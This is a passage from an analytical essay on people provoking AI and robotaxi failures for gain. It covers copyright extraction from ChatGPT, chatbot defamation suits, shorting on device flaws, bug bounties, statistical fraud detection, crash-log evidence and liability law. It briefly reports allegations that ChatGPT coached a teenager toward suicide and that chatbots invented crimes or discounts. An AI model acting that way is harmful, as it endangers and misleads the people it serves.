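These figures support OpenAI's argument that copying is rare in normal use, but small percentages can still mean many copies. At the rate found in real conversations, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim passages. The Times says the companies copied about six million articles from it alone, and 2.6% of that is more than 150,000. The publishers' experts used models and settings unavailable in the ordinary chatbot, so their results are better evidence of what the models had memorised than of what users see.

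OpenAI asked in March 2026 for the newspaper's prompts and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on the examples, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The request was reasonable, because a hundred copied passages mean something different after 200 attempts than after 50,000. Anyone who relies on provoked failures should also have to disclose the attempts that didn't produce one.

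OpenAI now accuses the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The publishers want damages for each article, and American law sets a usual minimum of $750 per infringed work. If all six million articles qualified, that minimum would come to $4.5 billion. In early November 2026, Stein had not yet ruled on whether the copying was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. If it was, the newspaper could lose its claim over training no matter how many passages its consultant extracted.

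### What the person typing knew

In a defamation case, the chatbot's answer is the alleged wrong, so it matters much more who asked for the answer and what that person believed. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. The answer falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the group. Riehl, who was on the group's board, doubted the answer and found within 90 minutes that it was wrong. He never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

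A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. The statement wasn't defamatory because Riehl hadn't believed it, and a reasonable reader who knew what he knew wouldn't have either. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless, and he had admitted that the statement did him no actual harm.

Nothing suggests that Riehl was trying to provoke a false answer, but the ruling would be a serious obstacle for anyone who tried. A person who coaxes a chatbot into a false accusation knows where it came from and won't believe it. To have a case, they need someone else to read it and be deceived, or an accomplice who will testify to having been deceived. But an accomplice could also testify against them, just as members of the crash rings could testify against one another.

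The ruling could hurt honest victims as well. The judge gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings that it makes mistakes. Goldman points out that if such warnings are enough, this kind of lawsuit cannot succeed. A person could then lose a job because an employer believed a chatbot's error, and have no remedy even though nobody provoked it.

The activist Robby Starbuck is raising the same questions in a lawsuit against Google. He alleges that its chatbots invented crimes and other misconduct by him. Google argued that Starbuck had "himself elicited at least some" of the answers and that this would rule out a defamation claim (Mind Matters, 2025). In July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). She left the new questions about AI undecided for now (Claims Journal, 2026).

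Traditional defamation law offers a sensible way to distinguish these cases. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, someone who consents to a defamatory statement generally can't sue over it. But a person who hears of a rumour and honestly asks what is being said doesn't lose the right to sue when the speaker repeats it. Applied to chatbots, this would protect someone who types "What do you know about me?" after a neighbour mentions a strange answer, but not someone who repeatedly asks the chatbot to describe his crimes.

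### Betting against the company

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. If he sells at $80 and the price falls by 10%, he can buy at $72 and keep $8 per share, minus the cost of borrowing. Shorting $10 million of shares would earn him about $1 million. The money comes from other investors, so he doesn't have to file a claim that the company could refuse.

The best-known attempt to profit from a technical flaw this way involved pacemakers. In 2016 a security company called MedSec found weaknesses in heart implants made by St. Jude Medical, and demonstrated attacks that could make a device malfunction or drain its battery within about two weeks. St. Jude had an address for reporting such problems, but MedSec took its findings to the investment firm Muddy Waters instead. Muddy Waters licensed the research and offered to pay MedSec based on how much the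 firm made by shorting St. Jude's stock, according to SecurityWeek.

The two companies published a report on 25 August, and St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day. Within a week, University of Michigan researchers said the report hadn't proved that the flaws existed (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). St. Jude sued both companies in September, alleging that they had deliberately spread false information to lower its share price (Fortune, 2016, *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters*).

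MedSec was right about at least some of the flaws. Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, written by a member of an outside team, reports that the team checked and confirmed several of them that autumn. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later issued a recall covering many of the devices. But in October 2016 it had said that the implants' benefits far outweighed any security risk, according to Lincoln Daily News. A patient who refused an implant because of the report could have been in more danger than one who accepted it.

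Muddy Waters defended going public by saying that St. Jude had neglected security for years. In its report, reproduced by Hedge Fund Alpha, the firm argues that a company approached privately might not have put patients before profits. That is a real concern, but the firm's own profit depended on how far the shares fell, so it earned more by making the flaws sound frightening. It could also take its profit whether or not St. Jude repaired them.

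An AI company could be an attractive target for the same scheme, because a single wrong answer can move its share price. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in a Google advertisement, and Google's parent Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Nobody had provoked the error, and it was probably not investors' only concern. Still, someone who could produce a convincing video of a robotaxi driving into a crowd would have reason to expect the company's share price to fall.

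Whether a short seller can keep the profit from a crash he provoked depends largely on what he tells investors. If he publishes the video as an example of ordinary driving, he misleads them and risks a fraud charge. If he explains how he set up the test and how often it failed, and nobody gets hurt, he has probably done nothing unlawful, but he will probably make less money because investors can see how unusual the conditions were.

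### What a provoked failure is worth

A failure that someone provokes for gain can still reveal a real fault. The landlord in *Havens* was lying to real applicants, and St. Jude's implants did have flaws. Companies have little reason to look hard for faults that embarrass them, and customers who encounter one rarely have the time or knowledge to prove it. The chance to profit attracts people who have both.

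A reward steers people towards the failures that pay best, which may not be the most harmful. When a law fixes damages at $5,000 per violation, a plaintiff gets as much for a harmless search on a car website as for a leaked medical complaint, and the search is easier to arrange. Short sellers favour listed companies because they can't easily bet against private ones, so a dangerous fault in a small start-up's product might earn them nothing.

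An operator can buy the same information for less with a bug bounty. In the earlier example, the operator detects a trick one time in ten, so someone who already knows the trick can expect to use it about ten times, earning 10,000 and costing the operator 20,000. A bounty of 12,000 leaves both better off, and the finder doesn't risk punishment.

However, that bounty wouldn't cover a search that costs 20,000. It would attract people who found the trick by accident or could search cheaply. To attract people who would have to spend 20,000, the operator would have to offer more than that, and so more than it would have lost to the trick. The larger bounty can still be worthwhile if the same flaw could injure somebody or if many people could share it.

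Bounties also compete badly with short selling. When OpenAI launched its bounty programme in April 2023, the top reward was $20,000. A short seller could make the same amount by shorting $200,000 of a company's shares if the price then fell 10%. Most researchers will still prefer the bounty, since they lack the capital and the price might not move. But a company can't expect to outbid an investment firm for a flaw that would frighten its shareholders.

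What a bug bounty excludes can matter more than how much it pays. OpenAI's programme didn't pay for problems with the content of a model's responses unless they also affected security. Someone who found that ChatGPT could reproduce newspaper articles would therefore have earned nothing for reporting it, although OpenAI later described this as a bug. A publisher would probably have sued anyway, because a bounty pays for the discovery but doesn't compensate the publisher for the copying.

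Bounties can attract trivial claims, just as damages do. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced that they would end their bounty after receiving a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI. An operator can discourage such reports by requiring a small deposit and returning it for any report made in good faith, though this also deters some beginners with genuine findings.

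Muddy Waters raised the remaining objection, that a company may pay for a report and then do nothing about it. Security researchers commonly address this by telling the company first and publishing after a fixed period. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. A deadline puts pressure on the company without giving the researcher a stake in its share price. Driving faults may need a longer period because they are slower to repair, and publishing before the repair would show fraudsters which manoeuvre to use.

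## Telling triggered failures from accidents

A bounty or a patch helps prevent future failures, but the operator must still decide how to handle the claims it has already received. It has to judge, mostly from indirect evidence, whether each claimant caused the failure on purpose. Car insurers have worked on this problem for decades, and their published results suggest that the methods are good for choosing which claims to examine but much weaker as proof against any one person.

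### Signs of a triggered failure

A robotaxi's log can cover the minutes before a crash, so an investigator can check whether the other car followed the robotaxi through several turns and closed the gap whenever it signalled. An honest driver may follow a robotaxi for two kilometres because both are using the same main road, but has less reason to follow one around a block.

The log also helps to show whether the other driver could have avoided the crash. Suppose a robotaxi begins a three-second lane change while a taxi is 12 metres behind it in the next lane, with both travelling at 10 metres per second. If the taxi holds its speed, the gap stays at 12 metres. If it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it closes the gap in about 2.8 seconds and hits the robotaxi just before the lane change ends. The taxi driver could have avoided the crash by not accelerating, but this does not prove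 intent, because an honest driver might have sped up to catch a green light.

Comparing claims can reveal other signs. The Wuhan police had two similar crashes to compare, and unrelated crashes should rarely involve the same passengers, clinic and lawyer. Timing can matter too. Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020) that car claims made soon after a contract began were more likely to be fraudulent. A robotaxi claimant usually has no contract with the operator, so a closer equivalent would be a burst of similar claims shortly after a software update.

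Investigators' lists of warning signs are less dependable. According to *An expert system for detecting automobile insurance fraud using social network analysis* (Šubelj, Furlan and Bajec, 2011), staged crashes happen late at night outside towns. The drivers are usually young men with several passengers, none of them children or old people, and the passengers often report serious injuries although the cars are barely damaged. But the New Orleans ring worked in a large city, and most of these signs would not have helped in Wuhan. Experienced staff can also look for the wrong signs. In Óskarsdóttir and colleagues' data, claims handlers were more likely to refer a claim for investigation if the police had attended the crash, but police attendance did not reliably distinguish confirmed fraud from other claims.

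### Why most flagged claims are honest

Suppose 1% of claims are triggered, and a test flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims, the test flags 90 of the 100 triggered ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged claims, or about 15%, are triggered.

The calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the test, the odds that a claim is triggered are 1 to 99. A triggered claim is 18 times as likely as an honest one to set off the test (90% divided by 5%), so each flag multiplies the odds by 18:

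after one flag: 1/99 × 18 ≈ 0.18, a probability of 15%

after two flags: 1/99 × 18 × 18 ≈ 3.3, a probability of 77%.

The second line applies to a claimant with two incidents, both flagged by the test. It assumes the flags are independent, so an honest person who has been flagged once is no more likely than any other honest person to be flagged again.

That assumption fails for a taxi driver who passes robotaxis all day. He is often close behind one and moves quickly into gaps, so a test that flags his first claim will probably flag his second for the same reason. Suppose 5% of honest claimants drive like this, and the test flags 60% of their claims but only about 2% of everyone else's. It still flags 5% of honest claims overall. But about 1.8% of honest claimants with two incidents are now flagged both times, instead of 0.25%, and the probability of deliberate triggering after two flags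 falls from 77% to 31%. If the operator knows that the claimant is one of these drivers and uses the 60% figure for him, two flags raise that probability from 1% to only about 2%.

A taxi driver is more likely than most drivers to have a second incident by chance, because he encounters robotaxis more often. Imagine a city where robotaxis collide with 500 of a million local drivers each year, and where a taxi driver has 20 times the average exposure. His chance of two collisions in a year is about one in 20,000. If the city has 20,000 such drivers, about one of them will have two collisions by chance in a typical year.

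A bug in the operator's own software can also cause innocent people to crash repeatedly. If it makes the operator's cars brake sharply at one junction, people who drive through there every morning may hit them more than once. A second sign of a different kind, such as a false statement about who was in the car, is therefore stronger evidence that the crashes were deliberate than another crash of the same type.

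### Scoring claims for audit

Dionne and colleagues used the same kind of multiplication to choose which claims to audit. They estimated how often each of their 13 warning signs appeared in fraudulent and in honest claims. A sign that appeared in 30% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, for example, would multiply the odds of fraud by six. Their model ranks all 8,192 possible combinations of signs by how suspicious they are. Under the best policy, the insurer pays claims with the 193 least suspicious combinations without an audit and audits the rest, which make up less than a tenth of all claims.

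This method also assumes that the signs are independent of each other. If "followed the robotaxi" and "was close behind when it changed lanes" each multiply the odds by six, a claim with both has its odds multiplied by 36, even though the two signs describe nearly the same fact. An operator should merge signs that overlap this much, or use a model that allows for the overlap.

The results depend heavily on how common fraud is. At the European insurer's rate of 8%, more than half of the audits found fraud. At a rate of 1%, the same policy would find it in only about one audit in seven, which is often enough to justify a quick check of the log but not an accusation.

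### Looking for links between claimants

Network analysis treats people, vehicles, crashes and businesses as points and draws a line between any two that appear together. Šubelj and colleagues applied it to 1,561 Slovenian collisions. Their program first picked out suspicious clusters of linked crashes. It then gave each person a score that rose with the scores of the people and crashes around them, and updated the scores several times so that they also reflected more distant links.

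Investigators had already classified 211 of the people. The program flagged 41 of the 46 fraudsters and 22 of the 165 others, so about two-thirds of the flags were right. But fraudsters made up 22% of that group. If they had made up 1%, only about 6% of flags would have been right at the same error rates. Šubelj and colleagues had also removed nearly all isolated crashes from the group, because they were looking for rings. The program would have no network to find if a lone driver hit one robotaxi.

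Óskarsdóttir and colleagues used a program to look for fraud in a few million insurance claims. It starts from known frauds and passes suspicion to the policyholders, garages, brokers and loss assessors involved, then to their other claims. Adding this network information raised a model's chance of ranking a randomly chosen fraudulent claim above a randomly chosen other claim from 66% to 79%. Guessing would give 50%. Even so, only about 7% of the most suspicious tenth of claims were known frauds, compared with 1.8% of all claims in the test. The true share may be higher, since investigators had never examined most of the others.

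A student thesis, *Evaluating Generalisability, Limitations, and Adaptations in Social Network Analytics-Based Insurance Fraud Detection*, repeated the method on real insurance data and also found that network information helped. Giving more weight to recent fraud and including more types of links added little benefit.

A more recent test suggests that the links matter most when little else is known about a person or company. In *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection*, Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues (2025) used Belgian data from the insurer Allianz to look for companies and company directors who had lied to get cover. On a scale where 1 is perfect, adding network information raised the score for companies only from 0.75 to 0.77, but for directors from 0.38 to 0.46. The model already had useful facts about each company, such as its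 legal form, but only an age group and gender for each director. On a separate set of healthcare data, a model given four simple facts about each provider did slightly better without the network. A robotaxi operator knows little about a stranger who hits one of its cars, so its situation is probably closer to the case of the directors, although lying on an application is a different kind of fraud from staging a crash.

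Both of these studies train their models on past investigations, so a model can reproduce the investigators' biases. If investigators have always been suspicious of taxi drivers, the records will contain more taxi drivers confirmed as fraudsters and the model will flag more of them. Tumminello, Consiglio and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Fraud Detection*, avoid this by assuming that people don't choose whom they crash with and looking for pairs of people who appear in the same accidents more often than chance would explain.

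The data come from an Italian archive that held records of about 16 million accidents in January 2018. If two people have each been in five of those accidents, the probability that they share at least two by chance is about one in 1.3 trillion. If all their accidents happened in a town with 20,000 accidents, the probability is about one in two million. Two honest lawyers in one town may share many cases, so judging links against national data can make ordinary local ones look suspicious.

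Tumminello and colleagues ask how far they could shrink the archive of accidents before a link between two people stopped looking suspicious. One pair had been in five and four accidents and shared three. Their link would still look suspicious if the archive were about 1,100 times smaller. Another pair had been in 1,230 and 870 accidents and shared 25. Their link would look suspicious only until the archive was about 70 times smaller. A robotaxi operator could make a similar correction by comparing a claimant with other people who drive on the same streets at the same hours.

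### Replaying the crash with a different driver

An operator can also rebuild a crash in a simulator from the robotaxi's log and replace the other driver with a model of an ordinary one. The simulation has to use the software version the car was running that day and let the robotaxi react to the new driver. The operator should vary the replacement driver's speed and reaction time over perhaps a thousand runs. If the crash disappears in 980 of them, the real driver did something unusual.

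Waymo has used this technique to measure safety. In 2021 its researchers reported simulations of 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing one driver at a time with Waymo's software. When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, no crash occurred. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes. In a later study, a model of a sober human who always watches the road avoided 62.5% of the crashes that another driver had started. Since even an attentive driver can't avoid every collision, failing to avoid one is weak evidence against a driver.

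No operator appears to have published a test of replay as a way to detect fraud. Replay can show that normal driving would have prevented a crash, but the result would be the same whether the driver was looking at his phone or crashed on purpose. The recording may separate the two better if the robotaxi tried to get out of the way, because a distracted driver doesn't respond to its movements, while someone aiming for it has to correct his course and speed when it moves.

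A chatbot's operator can replay a conversation hundreds of times at little cost, with a plain request for the same thing in place of a strange passage. If the bot originally granted a refund but refuses it in the replays, the passage probably caused the error. The operator still has to ask why the customer wrote it, because people also produce strange passages innocently, for example by pasting in an irrelevant email or writing in a second language.

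### Fleets, chatbots and single shops

A robotaxi operator has two advantages over a motor insurer: it has a record of every incident involving its cars, and it faces few claims. Waymo (2024) reported a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that found nine liability claims for property damage and two for injury over 25 million driverless miles. Compared with people driving recent-model cars, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. At the same rate, the 271 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026 would have produced about 120 claims. One employee could study each one for a day and finish within six months.

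Waymo's risk and insurance team reviews every collision, according to the company's *What to do after a collision*. The stated purpose is to decide what to do next and resolve claims quickly, so the reviewers may not be looking for patterns across claimants. The small number of claims also makes it hard to estimate what share are triggered. If one claim in ten were triggered, a sample of 11 claims would contain no triggered ones about 31% of the time.

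Chatbot operators have far more cases to check. Suppose a retailer's bot handles 100,000 refund requests a month and the retailer uses the test from the base-rate example. The test flags 5,850 requests, 4,950 of them honest. At five minutes each, checking them takes nearly 490 hours, or about three full-time employees, and many of the refunds may be worth less than the staff time. The retailer can instead search for unusual wording that appears in several accounts. Shared wording is a good sign of a shared trick, although honest customers also copy complaint templates from websites. Repetition by one named customer is a weaker signal than repetition by a driver with a number plate, because new accounts are easy to open.

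A shop that runs a single chatbot may never see the same trick twice. The British shop owner whose bot invented an 80% discount could not know whether the customer had tried the same thing elsewhere. Insurers have this problem too. If someone makes four false claims against insurers chosen at random from ten, there is about a 50% chance that no insurer receives more than one of them. Tumminello and colleagues could look for repetition across the whole country because Italian law requires every motor insurer to send its claims to the archive.

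The information companies share affects who gets hurt by a mistake. British insurers pool the names of known fraudsters in a register, so a wrong entry could follow someone from one company to the next. The Italian archive contains claims and doesn't label anyone a fraudster. Chatbot operators could share even less, because another shop needs only the wording of a trick to test its own bot. The customer's name can stay with the shop that has the evidence.

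### Honest people under suspicion

Investigators often find no fraud in the cases they examine, as these figures from three insurers show.

| Study | Cases investigators examined | Share not classed as fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Dionne and colleagues | 857 car claims | 21% |
| Óskarsdóttir and colleagues | Under 1% of all claims each year | More than half |
| Vandervorst and colleagues | Companies | About half |
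| Vandervorst and colleagues | Company directors | About three-quarters |

The table doesn't give a rate of false accusation. Some people investigators cleared had probably committed fraud that nobody could prove. Some of those classed as fraudsters may have been honest, since Dionne and colleagues counted suspected fraud as fraud. The Belgian figures also need caution because the numbers of cleared companies and cleared directors are identical in both periods, 5,666 and 4,277, which suggests the two groups overlap in some way.

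None of the three studies follows the honest people afterwards. An investigation may delay the money for a car that someone needs for work, and some people will give up a valid claim to end the questions. Network scores can also unfairly raise suspicion of a patient merely because other patients at the same clinic committed fraud. In a neighbourhood with only one clinic, that could affect nearly everyone who gets hurt.

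### Accusing a person or fixing the fault

The right level of proof depends on what the operator intends to do. Let p be the probability that a claim is triggered, G the loss from paying a triggered claim and W the harm from refusing an honest one. Refusing does less expected harm than paying only if

p > W / (W + G).

If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, the operator needs to be more than 90% sure that the claimant triggered the failure before refusing to pay. One flag makes that only 15% likely, and two independent flags make it 77% likely, so neither is enough for a refusal. One flag can still justify opening the log, which doesn't harm the claimant if the operator does it quickly.

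An operator can patch a fault without judging whether the claimant triggered it deliberately. If a chatbot pays a refund twice whenever a customer mentions two order numbers, the operator should repair it whether the last customer was a thief or had just placed two orders. The operator can pay the doubtful claim to avoid the risk of accusing an honest customer of fraud, and fix the fault to prevent both deliberate and accidental repeats.

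If an operator only patches the fault, the triggerer keeps the money and can look for another fault. Patching also works only if there is a fault to fix, and in Wuhan there may have been none. To stop paying for collisions like that, or for large or repeated claims, an operator has to make a case against the claimant. Investigators can spend their time on these cases because patching can deal with many of the small and doubtful ones.

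## Who holds the evidence and who must prove what

An operator that accuses someone of triggering a crash usually relies on its own log. The operator decides how long to keep that log, how hard to search for it and how to describe it. It also saves money whenever a court or insurer wrongly decides that an honest victim triggered the crash. In Wuhan, the robotaxi's logs cleared Baidu. If they had shown the car swerving into the taxi, Baidu would have benefited from nobody asking for them.

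### What the records contain

The table lists the main kinds of record.

| Record | Contents | How much it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder, under the US rule for most cars now on the road | The car's own speed, accelerator and brake use, and the force of the impact | About 5 seconds before a crash |
| Automated-driving record under UN Regulation 157 | When the system was on or off, when it asked the human to take over, when it began an emergency manoeuvre | 2,500 entries, meant to last about six months |
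| Self-driving sensor data, under California law | What the sensors detected | At least 30 seconds before a collision, kept for three years |
| Chatbot transcript | Both sides' messages | The whole conversation, for as long as the operator chooses |

The event data recorder in the claimant's car can help the operator, even though it has no camera and doesn't register other vehicles. In the earlier lane-change example, it would capture the taxi's whole 2.8-second acceleration, but not any tailing beforehand. A US rule adopted in December 2024 lengthens the record to 20 seconds for future models. Under US law, the data belongs to the car's owner, so the operator generally needs consent or a court order to read it.

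Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person sits ready to take over. The record it requires shows whether the person or the system was driving. That would expose an owner who crashed the car himself and blamed the automation, but it can't show whether another driver braked on purpose.

A robotaxi's sensors give the best view of another driver's behaviour, but California requires the operator to keep only the 30 seconds of data before a collision. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 300 metres in that time, which is too short to show that someone followed it around a block. Earlier data survives only if the operator chooses to keep it. The rule doesn't cover near misses, so an operator may delete records of failed attempts that would have revealed a pattern.

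A transcript contains everything the customer typed but not what he knew at the time. To replay the conversation, an investigator also needs the model version, the operator's standing instructions and any documents the model looked up, none of which a customer with a screenshot has.

### A brake check on video

A recording is most likely to reach investigators when it helps the person who made it. On 28 January 2025, Kenneth Pham Tran was driving a Jeep on Highway 101 in San Jose, California, when he felt that a truck had cut him off. According to Carrier Management, he caught up with it and braked hard in front of it twice. When the truck driver tried to change lanes, Tran moved to stay in front and braked a third time, and the truck hit him. He then called 911 to report a hit-and-run, told the police that he had been stopped in traffic, and filed a claim with his own insurer.

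The truck's dashcam had recorded the whole encounter, and another motorist had called 911 to report the Jeep. A jury convicted Tran of insurance fraud, vandalism and reckless driving. On 10 July 2026 a judge sentenced him to 60 days in jail and two years' probation and ordered him to pay more than $4,000 in restitution, according to the California Department of Insurance's *‘Road rage doesn’t pay’* (2026).

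The truck had a human driver, and Tran wasn't a triggerer in the strict sense, because he apparently braked out of anger and thought of the money afterwards. The case is still a good guide to what a recording can prove. Tran moved across to block the truck's escape, which was much stronger evidence that he wanted a confrontation than a single hard brake would have been. The video also disproved his story about stopped traffic, which he had told before he knew what the camera had recorded.

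### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a video call the next morning. Employees left the dragging out of their summary and tried to show a recording, but the relevant part didn't play. Cruise supplied the full video that day, but its written report left out the dragging, as did a second report on 11 October. NHTSA's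 *Consent Order* dates the first complete account to 3 November.

Somebody else had caused the first impact, and the pedestrian had been jaywalking. The reports left out the dragging, which was the one part of the crash that Cruise couldn't blame on another person. Nobody accused the woman of staging the crash, but a claimant who had to rely on reports like these would have lost her best evidence.

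Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, under a deal that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms. A California regulator had already fined it $112,500, and the woman its car dragged received a settlement reportedly worth $8 million to $12 million, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). If leaving the dragging out of its account had cut that settlement by a third, Cruise would have saved more than all three penalties combined. Losing its California driverless permits punished the company more than a fine alone would have.

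NHTSA had the complete video throughout. Giving a regulator the recording therefore isn't enough unless someone there compares it with the written report.

### The missing Tesla data

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company said for years that it didn't have the most important recording of a fatal crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, engaged. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for a dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

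Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "snapshot" of what its sensors had detected and marked its own copy for deletion. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023, and Tesla replied that it could not find a snapshot. But the Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computer, and the plaintiffs obtained it in 2024 while preparing to go to trial without the data. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety.

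The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused both in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Such severe sanctions usually require wilful or bad-faith conduct, harm to the other side's case, and a finding that milder sanctions would not be enough. Bloom found negligence but not enough evidence of intent, and the plaintiffs had the data three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the legal and expert costs that the missing data had caused them.

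Both sides then used the snapshot. It showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 mph. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he had been looking.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025). Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably influenced the verdict a great deal. If so, the jurors imposed a far larger penalty for it than the judge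 had. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed.

### Blaming the user

Operators can shift the blame without accusing anybody of fraud. In the Tesla appeal, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, argues that a reckless driver misused the car and overrode its safety features by pressing the accelerator. OpenAI has made a similar argument about a chatbot.

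In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI replied that his death resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to Futurism. The company said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

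According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, OpenAI also complained that the family had quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The judge can therefore read every message, but the parties still disagree about what the messages mean. A hundred referrals to a helpline are relevant, but so are the chatbot's other messages between them.

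The misuse defence covers many more cases than an accusation of triggering, because the operator doesn't have to show that the user wanted to gain anything. It could defeat a claim by a distressed teenager or a careless driver as easily as one by a fraudster. A sensible limit is to disallow the defence when the operator should have expected the use. Forbidding a use in the terms doesn't make it unforeseeable, since companies often forbid uses because they expect them.

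### The new European rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it harder for a company to benefit from withholding evidence. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Individuals can claim compensation for injury, lost data and damage to property, except property they use only for work. A cyclist hit by a robotaxi could claim against the company that built the driving software. A taxi driver could not claim for damage to a taxi used only for work, and a shop could not claim for a discount its chatbot gave away.

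A claimant who offers enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the company to disclose the evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. This would have helped the *Benavides* plaintiffs, who complained that Tesla had supplied some data in an unusable format. The company can also ask for the claimant's evidence.

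The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but with some help:

- The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances. The directive's example of a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.
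- Once there is a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a driver says that a robotaxi swerved into him for no reason, and the court accepts this as an obvious malfunction. The operator can produce a log showing that the driver sped up into the gap, and a simulation in which an ordinary driver doesn't crash. Under these rules, an operator that keeps good records therefore loses little to triggerers, but one that can't produce its log may have to pay them. National courts will have to decide whether deleting data on schedule, or never recording it, counts as a failure to disclose.

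Some American courts allow a similar inference from a malfunction. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that had exploded, and that the ruling preserved the state's presumption of a defect.

The directive doesn't help someone who sues an operator for carelessness in using another company's AI. The European Commission proposed a second directive with similar presumptions for such claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

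### Reports to regulators

American regulators learn about crashes mainly from the companies involved. When Cruise filed its reports, NHTSA required a first report within a day and an update on the tenth day, each with a written account of events before, during and after the crash. In 2025 it relaxed the deadlines and raised the damage threshold for reporting minor incidents, but the companies still write the accounts.

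In July 2026 IIHS criticised this system as too weak for monitoring driverless cars as they spread. NHTSA designed the reports mainly to find defects. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage. If a company keeps its mileage private, outsiders can't calculate its crash rate or tell whether its cars are being hit unusually often, which is one of the first things an investigator of staged crashes would want to know. The IIHS researchers also had to remove hundreds of redundant records, and judged that only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes were serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police. NAMIC, an American insurers' association, wants credible data on what causes losses as well as how often they happen, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

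The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the authorities more power over the evidence. They can make data collection and sharing a condition of letting a company's cars drive themselves. Giving them false safety information or withholding safety information is a crime, with heavier sentences if someone dies or is seriously injured. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. This should encourage frank answers, but insurers and courts must still decide whether a claimant acted deliberately.

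The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, including how long companies must keep data. The law reform bodies whose review led to the Act recommended keeping it for 39 months, because people in England normally have three years to sue over an injury.

### A sealed copy

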